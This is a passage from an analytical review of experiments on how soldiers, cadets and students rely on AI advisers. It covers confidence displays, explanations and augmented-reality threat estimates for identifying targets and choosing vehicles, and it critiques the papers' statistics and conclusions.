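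The 45 percent figures, which the paper calls algorithm aversion, are harder to accept. If the AI was right in half of the easier rounds, 45 percent of all those rounds is about 90 percent of the ones with correct advice. People are very unlikely to have rejected good advice that often. The count seems to include everyone who didn't change their answer, and many of them must have already had the right answer and agreed with the AI.

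The cadets and the public both switched answers in roughly a tenth of the rounds with correct advice, and the paper concludes that they were equally averse to good advice. However, aversion should be measured only in rounds where correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer. The cadets were better at the task, so they probably had fewer wrong answers to change. If so, they accepted a larger share of the corrections than the public did and were less averse to good advice.

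### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their education may be the reason, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. They rely partly on the cadets' response to the descriptions. But the researchers randomised the descriptions separately from the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" AI was wrong about half the time, just like the one still in testing. Cadets therefore gained nothing by switching more readily for the tested adviser.

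The cadets' response was still sensible, because they had feedback only in the practice rounds and no other way to judge the adviser, and a soldier should normally rely more on equipment that has passed its tests. Their response shows that they read and believed the description. It doesn't show that their reliance was calibrated, because calibrated reliance follows actual accuracy, and the adviser's accuracy did not vary. The students in Spain's study also relied more on an aid described as expert.

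The cadets' skill could explain why they distinguished between the two advisers. The public got 52 percent of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 50. Suppose people believe that a tested AI is right 80 percent of the time and an AI still in testing is right 60 percent of the time, and that the AI's mistakes are independent of their own. When someone who is right 77 percent of the time disagrees with the AI, the tested AI has a 54 percent chance of being right and the AI in testing has a 31 percent chance, so that person should switch to the AI's answer only if it has been tested. For someone who is right 52 percent of the time, the chances are 79 and 58 percent, so it makes sense to switch for both. The nine-country survey had already found that people with high practice scores paid more attention to the description.

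Skill may also explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, and a person who can recognise it will reject a false correction and accept a true one, whatever they think of AI. The difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. However, a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, and chance probably accounts for more than half of the variation in these scores. AI background had no significant effect in the same model, which weakens the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

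The groups also differed in when they answered and what they received. The public, drawn from nine countries, answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets answered three years later for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. Effort may matter more. The public's practice score was close to guessing, which suggests that many of them hadn't learned the task or weren't trying, and someone who clicks through without reading won't respond to a description of the adviser. A better comparison would use American students surveyed at the same time for the same course credit.

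Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets were more likely to use the tool's own confidence indicators, but the tool had none because the experimenters wrote the descriptions. Horowitz cautions in the article that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Explaining the advice or stating its confidence

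An explanation of how an aid reached its answer takes longer to read than a confidence figure but may expose a mistake. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft compared the two in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment in which participants managed unmanned vehicles but did not have to tell friends from enemies.

The 131 students had to choose the better of two vehicles for each mission, based on how long each would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily it would be detected. The importance of these three factors varied by mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could change the figures. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right on 75 percent of missions. The students had 25 seconds to accept its choice or take the other vehicle, and then learned which was correct.

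Every student completed 100 missions with little explanation and 100 with a fuller one. The fuller explanation showed the program's scores as bar graphs, along with the conditions it had taken into account. If the program had not accounted for the rain, the graph had no rain symbol. About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew these words meant 90 and 60 percent, which exactly matched how often the program was right.

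| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little explanation, no confidence | 85% | 72% | 1.79 |
| Little explanation, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 |
| Fuller explanation, no confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.18 |
| Fuller explanation, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 |

The fuller explanation raised the share of correct decisions by three to five percentage points. Students also decided about a second faster and reported a lower workload and more trust. With little explanation, they were right on 82 or 83 percent of missions, about the same as when they had practised without the program. The advice therefore seems to have helped them little unless they could see the reasons for it.

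Although the graphs exposed the program's mistakes, students caught no more of the wrong recommendations than before. They improved by accepting more of the correct ones. The extra agreement probably helped here, because students had been agreeing too little. When advice is right three times in four, the best criterion for a person with these levels of sensitivity is between −0.5 and −0.6, where a lower number means a greater readiness to agree. The explanation moved the average criterion from −0.25 to −0.39.

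Showing the program's confidence made no significant difference to any of the results, but the students did use the information. When the program's confidence was high, they accepted 91 percent of its correct advice and rejected 64 percent of its wrong advice. When its confidence was moderate, they accepted 87 percent of the correct advice and rejected 74 percent of the wrong advice.

The adjustment was too small, which helps to explain why it achieved so little. For a person with a d′ of 1.85, about the average at the two confidence levels, the best criterion is −0.22 when the program is somewhat confident and −1.19 when it is highly confident. The students' averages were −0.23 and −0.53, so their criterion was almost ideal when the program was somewhat confident, but they questioned its highly confident recommendations far too often. The comparison is rough because each student saw only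 five wrong high-confidence recommendations per 100 missions, but it fits the common finding that people shift their criterion by less than the odds justify.

Even perfect use of the confidence information would have improved accuracy only slightly. A person with the same d′ who used the best single criterion would be right on about 86 percent of missions, compared with about 88 percent for one who used the best criterion for each confidence level. The students who saw the confidence information were right on about 85 percent of missions, and those who did not were right on 84 percent. With about 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of one or two percentage points. The result is good evidence that this display did not help much, but not that confidence displays are useless.

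The researchers suggest several reasons for the result. One is that McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could gain a lot by rejecting low-confidence advice, which was usually wrong. The Recommender was right more than half the time at both confidence levels, so accepting its advice was the better choice at both. This explanation fits the calculations for soldiers, in which a display was much more useful when its figures fell on both sides of 50 percent.

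They also point out that the students had only one task, while graded alarms had helped people who were doing something else at the same time. This difference is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. They also suggest that the effects of high and low confidence cancelled out because the two were equally common. That would explain why the average willingness to agree didn't change, but not why accuracy didn't improve, since people who use confidence well make fewer mistakes at both levels.

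The students took about 11 seconds to make each correct decision. A soldier with three or four seconds would not have time to read three bar graphs, so an explanation on a rifle sight would have to be much simpler. It could perhaps mark the part of the target that the classifier had matched, which none of these experiments tried.

### Soldiers with a changing threat estimate

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) gave 36 active-duty American soldiers a confidence display for identifying friends and enemies. The soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a figure in uniform walk towards them from 50 or 75 metres away. They had to decide from its camouflage pattern, which was friendly, enemy or a blend of the two, whether the figure was friendly. They also watched nearby windows for a civilian.

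A box surrounded the figure in every condition. In two of the three blocks, the soldiers also saw an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, either as a bar that filled or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. The researchers expected both versions to improve accuracy and the dots to work best.

Neither display clearly reduced errors. The analysis covered 29 of the soldiers, and what mattered for their accuracy was how far away the figure started and how clear its camouflage was. The displays did seem to change the kind of mistake soldiers made with pure patterns at the longer distance. With only the box, about 18 percent of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38 percent of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, the figures were 33 and 37 percent. (The paper gives 39 percent of "enemy" answers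 for the bar, but with an uncertainty range of 1 to 22 percent, so one of those numbers must be a misprint.)

Gardony and colleagues describe the first pattern as caution about calling someone an enemy, which soldiers learn in training. They conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the target was hard to see, and so became less cautious. But they inferred this trust from the soldiers' answers. If soldiers did rely on the estimate more, they did not benefit, because their "friendly" answers were wrong about as often as before and their "enemy" answers may have been wrong more often. The increase from 18 percent (range 6 to 34) to 33 percent (range 20 to 47) is also uncertain.

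The timing may be the cause. Soldiers answered after an average of 3.3 seconds, in which a person walking briskly covers perhaps six metres. For a figure that had started 75 metres away, the estimate was then still close to its least accurate, although this was when soldiers had most reason to want help. A designer could delay the display until the estimate settled, but that would encourage soldiers to wait when waiting may be dangerous.

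Participants hurried partly because the researchers had added points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first. In the earlier version, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), soldiers took nearly 16 seconds on average. They misidentified 7 percent of figures in pure camouflage, compared with 27 percent in the faster version. The earlier experiment compared a box, a soft glow and no highlighting, and the highlighting made little difference to accuracy. It didn't display any confidence information.

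### When the confidence is wrong

The threat estimate in that experiment improved as the target came closer. *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examined classifiers whose confidence did not match their accuracy. Participants in an online experiment sorted images with the help of several classifiers. In most cases, when a classifier was highly confident but often wrong, people trusted it less, took longer to decide and performed worse. They evidently noticed a problem, but the bad advice still affected them. Although the task used ordinary images, the result supports the earlier calculation about an overconfident classifier.

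Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, had 12 civilians check a simulated system that reported troop movements from satellite data. The system stated its confidence whenever a participant opened a report for review. The researchers wanted to predict trust from measures such as heart activity and eye movements. They did not compare the system with one that gave no confidence, so the experiment did not test the value of the confidence statements.

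People may be more reluctant to follow an AI when more is at stake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Schneier (2026) describes in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They were making decisions about strikes rather than identifying a figure in front of them. They were averse to the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but explanations reduced this aversion. An explanation also made people readier to accept advice in the unmanned-vehicle experiment. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are good, and someone who wanted strikes approved faster could use the same explanations to overcome justified doubts.

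The Australian Army Research Centre reports on realistic simulations in which participants made moral decisions about lethal force with an AI aid. The findings suggested that people may sometimes ignore an aid's data entirely, although most researchers assume that people will give it at least some consideration. If a user ignores the aid's identification, it makes no difference how well the display conveys its reliability.
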